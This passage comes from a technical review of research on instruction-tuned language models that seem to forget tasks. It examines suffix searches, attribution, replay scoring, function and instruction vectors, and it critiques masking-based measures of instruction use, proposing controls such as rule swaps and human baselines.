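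| Model | Share of the explanation needed | Openings that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 80% | Not reported |

These full recoveries prove little, because the explanation gave many of the models the solution. The partial recoveries are more informative. The 7B and 13B models regained some of their performance with the first 20% of the explanation, which gave away the answer less than 5% of the time. One such opening states that the aim is to establish the logical relationship between two sentences, which restates the task without solving it. If a model does better with an opening like this, its problem was at least partly that the original instruction had failed to set the task.

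### Recovery with a meaningless suffix

Leaked answers might explain the first result, so Sun and colleagues ran a second test that left the instruction intact. For each task, they took 100 examples that the model had got right before the later training and wrong after it. For each example, they ran an automated search for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text added after the instruction, that would steer the model towards the right response. With a suffix, the models got more than 90% of the examples right, and Mistral-7B got all of its MNLI examples right.

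The researchers call this direct evidence that the models had not lost their abilities, but it is weaker than that because correct answers guided the search. In one version, the search targeted the answer itself, and a search that can push a model towards "entailment" might push it towards "contradiction" just as easily. The other versions targeted only the first 20% of a correct explanation, so the model still had to produce the rest. That is better evidence, but each example had its own suffix, and the suffixes weren't always neutral. One for a yes-or-no task included "doesn", "mentioned" and "However". Searching equally hard for wrong answers, or trying each suffix on other examples, would have shown how much the search contributed.

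The explanations also raise doubts. Sun and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare them with the ones the same model had written before forgetting. On MNLI, the failed explanations scored 0.28, those written with a suffix scored 0.29, and those from a model that had replayed old examples scored 0.44. The suffixes therefore restored the right answers but little of the original reasoning, at least in its original words. The researchers note that models with a suffix still tended to produce words that belonged to the newer task.

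### Lower attribution in failed answers

To find out why the models failed, the researchers measured attribution from the instruction to the explanation. They averaged the gradient over 20 steps, summed the absolute values across attention heads, and divided by the number of sentences in the explanation. In a model that had received the later training, attribution to the instruction was generally lower for incorrect explanations than for correct ones, especially in the early layers.

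They also measured the difference between each model's attribution scores for its own explanation and for the reference explanation, before and after forgetting. This difference was generally larger after forgetting, though it was smaller in some layers, and replaying old examples reduced it. Sun and colleagues conclude that reduced reliance on the instruction is a key factor in pseudo forgetting.

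The pattern fits that conclusion, but "instruction" here means the whole prompt, including the sentences to classify. An explanation of why a text is about health will draw less on two sentences about something else, whatever led the model to begin that explanation. Low attribution could therefore be a result of choosing the wrong task rather than the cause. Measuring attribution to the task definition and the input separately would help to distinguish these possibilities. Because the score uses absolute values, it also doesn't distinguish words that make the explanation more likely from words that make it less likely.

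### A ratio of perplexities

The researchers turned their idea into a score for choosing which old tasks to replay. With $R$ for the reference explanation and $I$ for the prompt, their Rationale-Guidance Difficulty is

$$\mathrm{RGD} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(R \mid I)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(R)}.$$

The numerator of the ratio is the current model's perplexity on the explanation, given the prompt. The denominator is the perplexity of the earlier model, before forgetting, on the same explanation without the prompt. If the earlier model has a perplexity of 4 and the current one 2, the ratio is 0.5. If the current model's perplexity rises to 6, the ratio is 1.5, and the task gets more replay.

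The logarithm of this ratio is a log-likelihood gain per token with the sign reversed, except that the two probabilities come from different models. This makes the ratio hard to interpret, because it rises both when the prompt no longer triggers the right ability and when later training has damaged the ability itself. Using the current model for both perplexities would come closer to isolating the effect of the prompt.

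Sun and colleagues justify the ratio with a short derivation. They suppose that an instruction $i$ activates one of several abilities $c_n$, which then produces an explanation $r$:

$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_n p(r \mid c_n)\, p(c_n \mid i).$$

They then assume that abilities are independent, in the sense that

$$p(r \mid c_n)\, p(c_m \mid i) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } m \neq n.$$

The paper assumes that an ability responds only to its own instruction and produces only its own explanations. It concludes from this that the probability of activating the right ability $c^*$ is $P(r^* \mid i)/P(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the right explanation.

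The assumption is too strong for the purpose. If the right ability can produce the explanation at all, every other ability must have a probability of zero under that instruction. The instruction could then never activate the wrong ability, which is exactly what seems to have happened in the "Health and Wellness" example. (The researchers do say that the assumption holds "under normal circumstances".)

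A weaker assumption is enough to give the ratio some meaning. Suppose only the right ability can produce the right explanation, but an instruction may activate any ability. Then

$$\frac{P(r^* \mid i)}{P(r^*)} = \frac{p(r^* \mid c^*)\, p(c^* \mid i)}{p(r^* \mid c^*)\, p(c^*)} = \frac{p(c^* \mid i)}{p(c^*)}.$$

The result is how many times more likely the right ability is to be active with the instruction than without it. If the ability is active 10% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time with it, the result is 9. This isn't a probability and can't be compared directly between tasks. Even the weaker assumption is doubtful here, since three of the 15 tasks are natural language inference and four are sentiment analysis, and tasks of the same type surely share abilities.

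Dividing the replayed examples according to RGD raised final average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.8 points over giving every old task an equal share. Replay itself had a much larger effect, with equal shares scoring 7 to 43 points higher than no replay. InsCL, which chooses by task similarity, did slightly better than RGD on Mistral-7B and slightly worse on Llama-2-7B.

### Restoring a task from the inside

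Making the same internal change for every question is a more convincing test for a hidden ability, because a fixed change can't contain the individual answers. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, after continual instruction tuning on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. They used function vectors, which are compact internal representations of a task. To get one, they showed the model worked examples of the task, found the ten attention heads with the most effect on the right answer, and added up those heads' average outputs.

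In one comparison, adding a task's original function vector back into the trained model raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they come from whichever of five layers worked best. The gain from subtraction is still striking, since subtraction gives the model no information about the old task and only weakens the influence of the new one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

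Work on factual recall suggests something similar, with an important qualification. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that a drop in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment" rather than knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested a similar idea by training OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts until it stopped recalling many old ones. When they removed the single strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, so the recovery wasn't a side effect of disturbing the weights.

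Besides the sudden loss of access, Palit and colleagues found a slower loss of individual facts, which the edit didn't undo. A model that fails at an old task may therefore have lost part of the ability and be failing to use the rest.

A model that fails to follow an instruction may still have the ability the instruction calls for. If the instruction just no longer triggers that ability, teaching the model the task from scratch may be unnecessary.

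### Where a model represents the instructed task

Function vectors usually come from worked examples, so they don't show what a model does with an instruction in words. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied this in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of instructions that apply to the same input. For an adjective, the model had to give either the comparative form or the opposite. For an animal, it had to give the typical colour or say whether the animal can fly.

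Their main experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. In the first run, the model received the instruction and the input, and the researchers saved its state at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. In the second run, the model received only a filler token and the input. Copying the saved state into the filler's position moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The state at that one token, formed before the model processed the input, therefore contained enough information about the instruction to influence the answer.

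The researchers call these states instruction vectors. Copying them at two layers together often helped more than the sum of the improvements from copying at each layer alone, as with layers 3 and 7 for the question about flying. The measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, could explain part of this. Moving from rank 100 to rank 10 adds 0.09, while moving from 10 to 1 adds 0.9, so two equally useful steps can look very unequal. However, the 7B models showed the same pattern when the researchers used the answer's raw score. Their significance tests are harder to accept because they gave equally strong results for a layer paired with itself, where the joint effect can't exceed the sum of two positive effects.

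Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention links from the instruction to the answer in the 1B models. In the early layers, the models used mostly the same attention heads for different instructions, but in later layers the active heads differed. They conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", which determine the pathways that later layers use to process the input. This evidence is less direct than the patching results, because the tracing covers only the strongest links and changes nothing in the model.

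The instruction about flying is an exception. Its second sentence asks for "yes" or "no", but the end of the first sentence, which already states the whole task, had the most influential paths of the positions the researchers examined. So a model may represent the task and the answer format at different points, and could lose one while keeping the other.

### Representing an instruction and using it

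Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the task from an instruction vector. It was right more than 98% of the time, even though each instruction came in 200 wordings. But the probe did just as well on models that had not yet had instruction tuning. A model's internal state evidently differs between tasks before the model has learned to follow instructions well, so being able to identify the task from that state doesn't show that the state controls the answer.

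Attribution may also underestimate the effect of instruction vectors, because it examines one component at a time and vectors at different layers can work together. Suppose two layers each raise an answer's score by 0.1 alone, but together raise it by 0.8. Testing them separately would suggest a total effect of 0.2. A low attribution score for an instruction may therefore mean that the method missed how the model uses it. A high score is also uncertain, because it is estimated from gradients and no one has checked what happens when the link is cut.

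Replacing the representation is a stronger test. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) replaced the part of a model's internal state that represents the task with a representation of a randomly chosen mixture of tasks. In one experiment, the divergence between the model's output and what that mixture should produce fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the researchers assigned the task vectors to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The output depended on which task the state represented, not just on whether the state had been altered.

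The same approach could separate an instruction that has no effect from one that loses to a habit. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) sets out such a test for world action models, which control robots and also predict how a scene will change. Suppose the instruction names object A, but training has made the model expect to pick up object B. With $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the objects themselves, $P$ for the expectation and $I$ for the instruction, the difference between the model's representations of the two objects is

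$$\Delta_A = (v_A - v_B) - P + I$$

when the instruction names A, and

$$\Delta_B = (v_A - v_B) - P - I$$

when it names B. Half the difference between these two quantities is $I$, so the researchers can isolate the instruction's contribution and amplify it. They can also leave it alone and shift the expectation from B to A. If the robot reaches for A in both cases, the instruction was present all along and the expectation was overriding it. If $I$ is close to zero to begin with, the model never registered which object the instruction named.

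## What a fall in likelihood can and cannot establish

He and colleagues read a high masking score as sensitivity to the task and a low one as a possible sign that the model uses only part of the instruction. Either reading can be wrong. The reference answer can become less probable because the masked prompt looks strange, or because the mask hides the permitted answers. If the rest of the prompt makes the task obvious, the answer can also stay just as probable in a model that uses the whole instruction. Running the model on differently altered prompts can test most of these explanations, usually without new training.

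### How LLaMA-2 processes the mask

Some language models are trained to treat a special mask symbol as a missing word, but LLaMA-2, the model in the English experiments, was not. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists its special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text and the boundaries of system and user messages. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation describes one more, for unknown text, but no mask token. The model therefore receives [MASK] as ordinary text, split into tokens from its vocabulary of 32,000.

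LLaMA-2's training data probably included these characters, in web pages and code about older models, and the model may treat them as a gap to fill. Or it may treat the prompt as an unfinished template and ask for the missing text. That would be a sensible reply, but it would make the reference answer less probable whichever words were masked.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models that generate text one token at a time have not learned a way to represent missing information. The model in that paper learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so a mask does represent missing information for it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats a mask token as a neutral replacement that does not make the input unfamiliar. This may be true for a model trained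 with such a token, but nothing in LLaMA-2's ordinary training would make it true for LLaMA-2.

The models that He and colleagues compared also differ in this respect, because only KPIG trains on masked instructions. But its penalty only keeps KPIG's predictions on those instructions close to an earlier copy's, so it does not specifically teach KPIG what the mask means.

### Retraining on damaged inputs

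*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much unfamiliar input can reduce a model's accuracy. The researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53% accuracy on similar images. The remaining pixels evidently contained most of the necessary information, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike anything in training. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

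Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model is a different model. Retraining on masked instructions would therefore not show which words the original model used, and Kung and Peng's main experiment has the same limitation.

Hooker and colleagues give an artificial example with 16 features, only four of which carry a signal about the right answer. When the other 12 were removed, the performance of a model trained on all 16 fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until some of the four were removed too. Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as misleading because the 12 features carry no signal. However, the formula that generated the data gives all 16 features a shared source of noise. A model can estimate the noise from the 12 and subtract it from the four, and the original model very likely did so. Retraining therefore showed which features a model needs, and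 the fall without retraining at least partly showed which features the original model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a map of important pixels could improve its score in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, even when the processing used no information about the model or the data. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information, so removing a whole patch probably removes more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. The same is likely true of text. Since key parts are unbroken runs of words, a fair control should mask unbroken runs too.

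### A reply to the objection

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of this argument. For a single trained model, they argue, the cause of the fall in confidence is clear. The researcher replaced some words, and the model responded to the replacement. A model trained on prompts like the masked one would be a different model. On this view, the masking score correctly describes how a given version of LLaMA-2 responds to [MASK].

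Hase and colleagues still think such scores mislead people, who expect them to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the mask never appeared in that data, the model's response to it depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting values of the parameters. Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Suppose (with invented numbers) that it gives "great" a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives the mask alone 0.8. Masking the word lowers the probability by only 0.1, so the word seems to matter little. A model from another training run might give the mask 0.3. The fall would then be 0.6, and the word would seem to matter six times as much, although both models learned the same thing about "great".

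Hase and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual training, which adds a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden and the correct answer unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important words seemed to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they searched at random for the most damaging words to hide. Hiding those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 points after counterfactual training. They attribute the difference to ordinary models not having been trained on texts with missing words.

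Some of that difference may have another cause, which would be a serious problem when the masked text is an instruction. The extra copies reward the model for giving the right answer without the hidden words. If a task's definition never changes, the model could easily learn to answer from whatever is left unmasked. Its masking score would then approach zero because the training had taught it to ignore part of the instruction. It would be safer to mask words only in tasks that the researcher does not plan to test. The model could then learn what a mask means without learning which answers go with a particular masked instruction.

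### Separating the mask from the missing words

Easier controls change only the prompt. The fifth wording of the User and Agent task replaces the four key parts with four [MASK] symbols. As a control, a researcher could keep the full instruction and insert four [MASK] symbols between its sentences, so that the model gets the odd text but loses no information. If the right answer still becomes less probable, the symbols caused the drop.

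The masking score lacks a baseline, which masking an equal amount of other text would provide. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses random masking as a baseline with RoBERTa, an older model that reads text without generating it. The User and Agent instruction has too few other words for a full match, but a researcher could mask 20 key words and 20 other words, in the same number of runs. If the probability of the right answer fell by 0.35 for the key words and 0.30 for the others, most of the fall would have little to do with which words were masked.

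This control works only if the task doesn't require the other words, but the opening sentence of that instruction names the User and the Agent. Masking an added sentence of irrelevant background would avoid the problem. He and colleagues leave the effects of masking other parts of an example, such as the context and demonstrations, to future work.

Deleting the key parts instead of masking them adds no symbol, but it can leave fragments such as "Your responsibility is to." Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided deletion for this reason and replaced words with [REDACTED]. They also told the model that the text might contain redacted words, and allowed it to answer "unknown". This notice had little effect on the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 when the text was complete.

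Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words, using RoBERTa and the similar model BERT. Inserting a mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words did the least damage. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. But both models were pretrained with a mask token, so the good result for masks may not carry over to LLaMA-2. Blocking attention might be the better choice for LLaMA-2 because it adds no unfamiliar token to the prompt.

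*ReAGent* (2024) replaces words with others that RoBERTa predicts from the surrounding text. This keeps the prompt fluent but can turn an instruction into a different one. If "identify the speaker" became "identify the topic", a model would be right to change its answer. Vague wording such as "Your responsibility is to complete the task" is less likely to introduce a different instruction. If masking, deletion and vague wording all lower the probability by similar amounts, the mask symbol is unlikely to be the cause of the fall.

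Paraphrasing the key parts of an instruction tests whether the model relies more on their meaning or their wording. Replacing "identify the speaker" with "decide who is talking" should barely change the probability. If the probability falls as far as it does under masking, the model depends more on the familiar wording than on the meaning.

### When the mask hides the permitted answers

As the untuned model in the letter-case test showed, a fairly high score can come from using permitted labels without choosing well between them. Take a line that the User wrote, and suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

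| Instruction | "User" | "Agent" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

If each label is one token, the masking score at $\alpha = 0.3$ is 0.3 × 0.54, or 0.162, which is more than half the maximum. Yet "User" is twice as probable as "Agent" in both rows. To remove the effect of the answer format, a researcher can compare the labels only with each other:

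$$q(\text{User}) = \frac{P(\text{User})}{P(\text{User}) + P(\text{Agent})}.$$

This share is 0.67 with either instruction, so the key parts did nothing to help the model identify the speaker.

A similar control leaves the list of labels in the prompt and masks only the other key parts. Neither control replaces the original score, because using the permitted labels is part of following the instruction. Reporting the original score alongside the control results would show whether the key words affected the form of the answer, the choice between answers, or both.

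### When a careful reader would lose little

A prompt often gives away the task in more than one place. The input may suggest an obvious question, worked examples may show what to do, and the mask may miss an important sentence, as it did in the sixth wording of the User and Agent instruction. Suppose a prompt has both a clear definition and two worked examples, and the right answer has these invented probabilities:

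| Prompt | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 |
| Key parts masked | 0.88 |
| Examples removed | 0.87 |
| Key parts masked and examples removed | 0.40 |

When the prompt includes examples, masking only the key parts of the definition lowers the probability by just 0.02. Without the examples, the same masking lowers it by 0.47. The model can evidently use the definition, but doesn't need it when it has the examples.

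*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the general problem that when several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing one may change nothing. Its examples are from inside neural networks and include backup components that take over when another component stops working. A model could treat a prompt in a similar way, using the key parts whenever they are present and the examples only when they are not. The key parts would then determine its answer in every run without masking, but masking them would have almost no effect.

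Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied such compensation in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other components normally counteracted those neurons, but did so less when the researchers suppressed the neurons' signal, so the verdict changed less than it otherwise would have. A researcher who only deleted the main neurons could therefore underestimate their importance.

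Ahmad and colleagues add that deleting a component changes its value by an amount that depends on the data. Replacing its value with the one from a matching statement that has the opposite answer provides a fixed point of comparison. Components are only analogous to the words of an instruction, but masking words has a similar drawback. No one knows how much masking changes the model's representation of an instruction, and the amount surely varies from one instruction to another.

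Researchers could set a human baseline by testing how much accuracy careful readers lose when given the masked instruction with the same input and examples. If people got 95% right with the full instruction and 90% with the masked one, a similarly small drop in a model would be no cause for concern. The fairest comparison would be with people who had already practised the task, since a tuned model may have trained on hundreds of examples of it.

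### What people do with odd instructions

People can also do well when an instruction is irrelevant rather than masked. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave online workers the kind of templates that Webson and Pavlick had given to models. Each worker saw one test item with two passages and answered "yes" or "no". In one template, the only text besides the passages was a complaint about Middle English inflections. People still gave the right answer for natural language inference 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. So people normally do the obvious task when the instruction is useless, and doing so isn't evidence of careless reading.

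Instructions that clearly asked for something else had a different effect. In one item, the first passage states that a female rabbit is called a doe, and the second asks whether one is called a buck. The instruction asks whether the passages have many similar words, so the right answer is "yes", while the answer to the inference task would be "no". The researchers chose every misleading item so that the two tasks had opposite answers, so a one-word answer showed which task someone had done.

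People generally did the task the instruction described. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, for example, none of them gave the inference answer. T0++ and GPT-4 always gave it, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 gave it 60% of the time. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 was the closest to people, though its results varied widely.

The researchers excluded 93 people, mainly for answering too fast, so the human baseline represents fairly attentive readers. That suits a test of whether a model reads carefully, but a random sample of workers would probably have answered more like the models.

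### Swapping one rule for another

The same design can improve the masking test. Instead of hiding a rule, a researcher replaces it with a different valid rule and scores the right answer to each. Here is an invented example. A model trains on this instruction:

> Write 1 if the User spoke and 2 if the Agent spoke.

The swapped version is:

> Write 1 if the Agent spoke and 2 if the User spoke.

Both sentences contain exactly the same words and the same permitted answers. For a line that the User spoke, the right answer is 1 under the original rule and 2 under the swapped one. Two models give these probabilities for the answer 1:

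| Model | Original rule | Rule masked | Masking score | Swapped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.9 |

The rest of the probability always goes to the answer 2, and both models do equally well on lines that the Agent spoke. Suppose also that deleting the rule has the same effect as masking it, and that masking other words or paraphrasing the rule changes nothing. The two models then get identical results in every test except the swap.

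Model A applies whichever rule it is given. Model B needs the words "User", "Agent", "1" and "2" to recognise the task, but it doesn't combine them into a rule and instead uses the pairing it learned in training. Yin and colleagues' experiments with shuffled definitions suggest that real models get part of the benefit of a definition from its words alone.

Scoring both answers also helps to distinguish an instruction that has no effect from one that loses to a habit. Let

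$$L(i) = \log_2 \frac{P(1 \mid i)}{P(2 \mid i)}$$

be the model's preference for 1 over 2 under instruction $i$, in bits. Suppose that habit contributes $h$ bits in favour of 1 under either rule, and that the rule contributes $s$ bits in favour of whichever answer it requires. As in the robot test with objects A and B, half the difference between the two preferences isolates the rule's contribution, and half the sum gives the habit's:

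$$s = \frac{L(\text{original}) - L(\text{swapped})}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{L(\text{original}) + L(\text{swapped})}{2}.$$

For model A, $s$ is 3.17 and $h$ is zero. For model B, the values are the other way round. A third model might give the answer 1 a probability of 0.9 under the original rule and 0.7 under the swapped one. It still prefers the wrong answer after the swap, so a count of its most likely answers would put it with model B. But $s$ is 0.97 and $h$ is 2.20, which means that the rule has a real effect and the habit is stronger. (The calculation assumes that habit and rule simply add up in bits, which may be only roughly true.)

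The letter-case test by He and colleagues was a swap of this kind. It clearly distinguished the untuned model from LM-Cocktail, although the two models had similar masking scores.

Swaps have limits too. The new rule must apply to the same inputs, which is easy to arrange for labels and harder for a task like writing a story. If the prompt has worked examples, they must follow the new rule as well, or the prompt will contradict itself. A model can also fail because the new rule is too hard for it, so it helps to know whether it could follow that rule before tuning. And a model may pass a single swap with very little skill, for example by copying lower-case labels from the prompt.

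### Models that don't show their probabilities

The masking score can't be computed directly for a closed model that returns only text. Even if a service gives the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the right answer may drop off that list when the instruction is masked, which is when its probability matters most.

For short answers, repeated runs can replace some of the missing information. Suppose the right label appears in 180 of 200 answers with the full instruction and 100 of 200 with the masked one. The estimated fall in probability is 0.40, with a margin of error of about 0.08, which is precise enough to detect a large effect. But if the true probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, 200 runs will produce about four right answers with the full instruction and probably none with the masked one. If there are none, the log-likelihood gain can't be estimated. Repeated runs also help little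 with summaries or titles, because a model will hardly ever produce the exact reference answer.

A swap is often more practical. Calculating $s$ and $h$ still requires probabilities or many runs, but detecting a clear change from one right answer to the other does not.

Asking a model which words it used would be much less reliable. Madsen and colleagues had models list the words they needed for an answer, then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again in a new session. If the list was right, the model should have answered "unknown". The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 passed this test on two of the four datasets. The test also depends on the model understanding what "[REDACTED]" means, so a failure could come from the mask rather than the list.

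### Models that reason before answering

Another difficulty arises when a model writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning can restate the instruction. Given the User and Agent prompt, a model might first write that it has to decide who spoke and reply with one of two labels. It can then answer from that sentence without using the instruction's original words.

If $r$ stands for the reasoning, the probability of the answer $y$ is

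$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r),$$

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before answering. No one can compute this sum in full, but a researcher can estimate it by generating many pieces of reasoning and averaging the probability of the answer after each.

The masking score can depend on whether the researcher generates new reasoning after masking the instruction. In an invented example, the right answer, a one-token label, has a probability of 0.95 under the full instruction. If the researcher masks the instruction but keeps the old reasoning, the probability might fall only to 0.94, for a masking score of 0.003. With new reasoning, the model might guess the task correctly in 60% of runs, giving the answer a probability of 0.95, and guess wrongly in the rest, giving it 0.05. The average is then 0.59 and the score is 0.108. The model used the instruction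 in both cases, but in the first its old reasoning made up for the masked words.

Generating new reasoning gives the better estimate of the instruction's total effect. Keeping the old reasoning shows whether the model still needs the original wording after it has written that reasoning. To calculate the log-likelihood gain, the researcher should average the probabilities across runs before taking the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms would give far too much weight to the runs in which the model guessed wrongly.

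A reasoning model may also notice the mask and decide that it can't tell what to do. Asking the user for the missing text would then be a better response than guessing, even though the reference answer would become very improbable. Reading a sample of the responses would show how often this happens.

### What "understanding a task" would have to mean

These tests can provide evidence about whether a model understands a task only if understanding affects what the model does. Let $A(i, c)$ be the right answer to instruction $i$ with input $c$. On a behavioural view, a model understands a family of tasks to the extent that its answers match $A(i, c)$ over a wide range of instructions and inputs. The range should include instructions that are reworded without changing the right answer, as well as instructions whose rules are changed so that the right answer is different.

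Masking is an indirect test by this definition. A masked instruction may have no right answer, because the words that would determine it are gone. The response shows how the model handles missing information, so a researcher has to infer how it handles complete instructions. Swapping key words gives more direct evidence, because both versions of the instruction have a right answer.

Some critics object that the right behaviour can have the wrong cause. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test within that length, including every swap, just by looking up the reply. Most people would hesitate to say it understood anything.

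No real model could store that much, and a good test can make even a smaller table of answers implausible. For example, ten rules, ten sets of labels and ten output formats combine into 1,000 instructions. If a model trains on 50 of them and gets nearly all the others right, it can't be recalling stored answers. It might still have a shortcut that works for these 1,000 and fails elsewhere, so someone who shares Block's concern has good reason to look at measurements inside the model as well.

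John Searle's broader objection is that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, and produces answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system of person and rule book understands, even though the person doesn't. The masking test can't help settle this dispute. If Searle is right, no language model understands its instructions, whatever its score.

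The behavioural definition can also be too strict. Someone who writes last year's date in early January still knows what year it is. Similarly, a model may have a working grasp of a new rule but give the old answer out of habit, like the third model in the swap example. Failure on a swap is stronger evidence against understanding when $s$ is close to zero than when the rule has a substantial effect but a strong habit outweighs it.

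Madsen and colleagues say that no one can prove a model understands what a user intends, and they suggest prioritizing the user's intent when judging deployed systems. That standard is enough for many purposes. For example, a company that sorts merchants and items into categories can test its model without settling what understanding is. It can replace the list of permitted categories in the instruction, run the model on the same items, and count how many answers come from the new list and how many of those are right.
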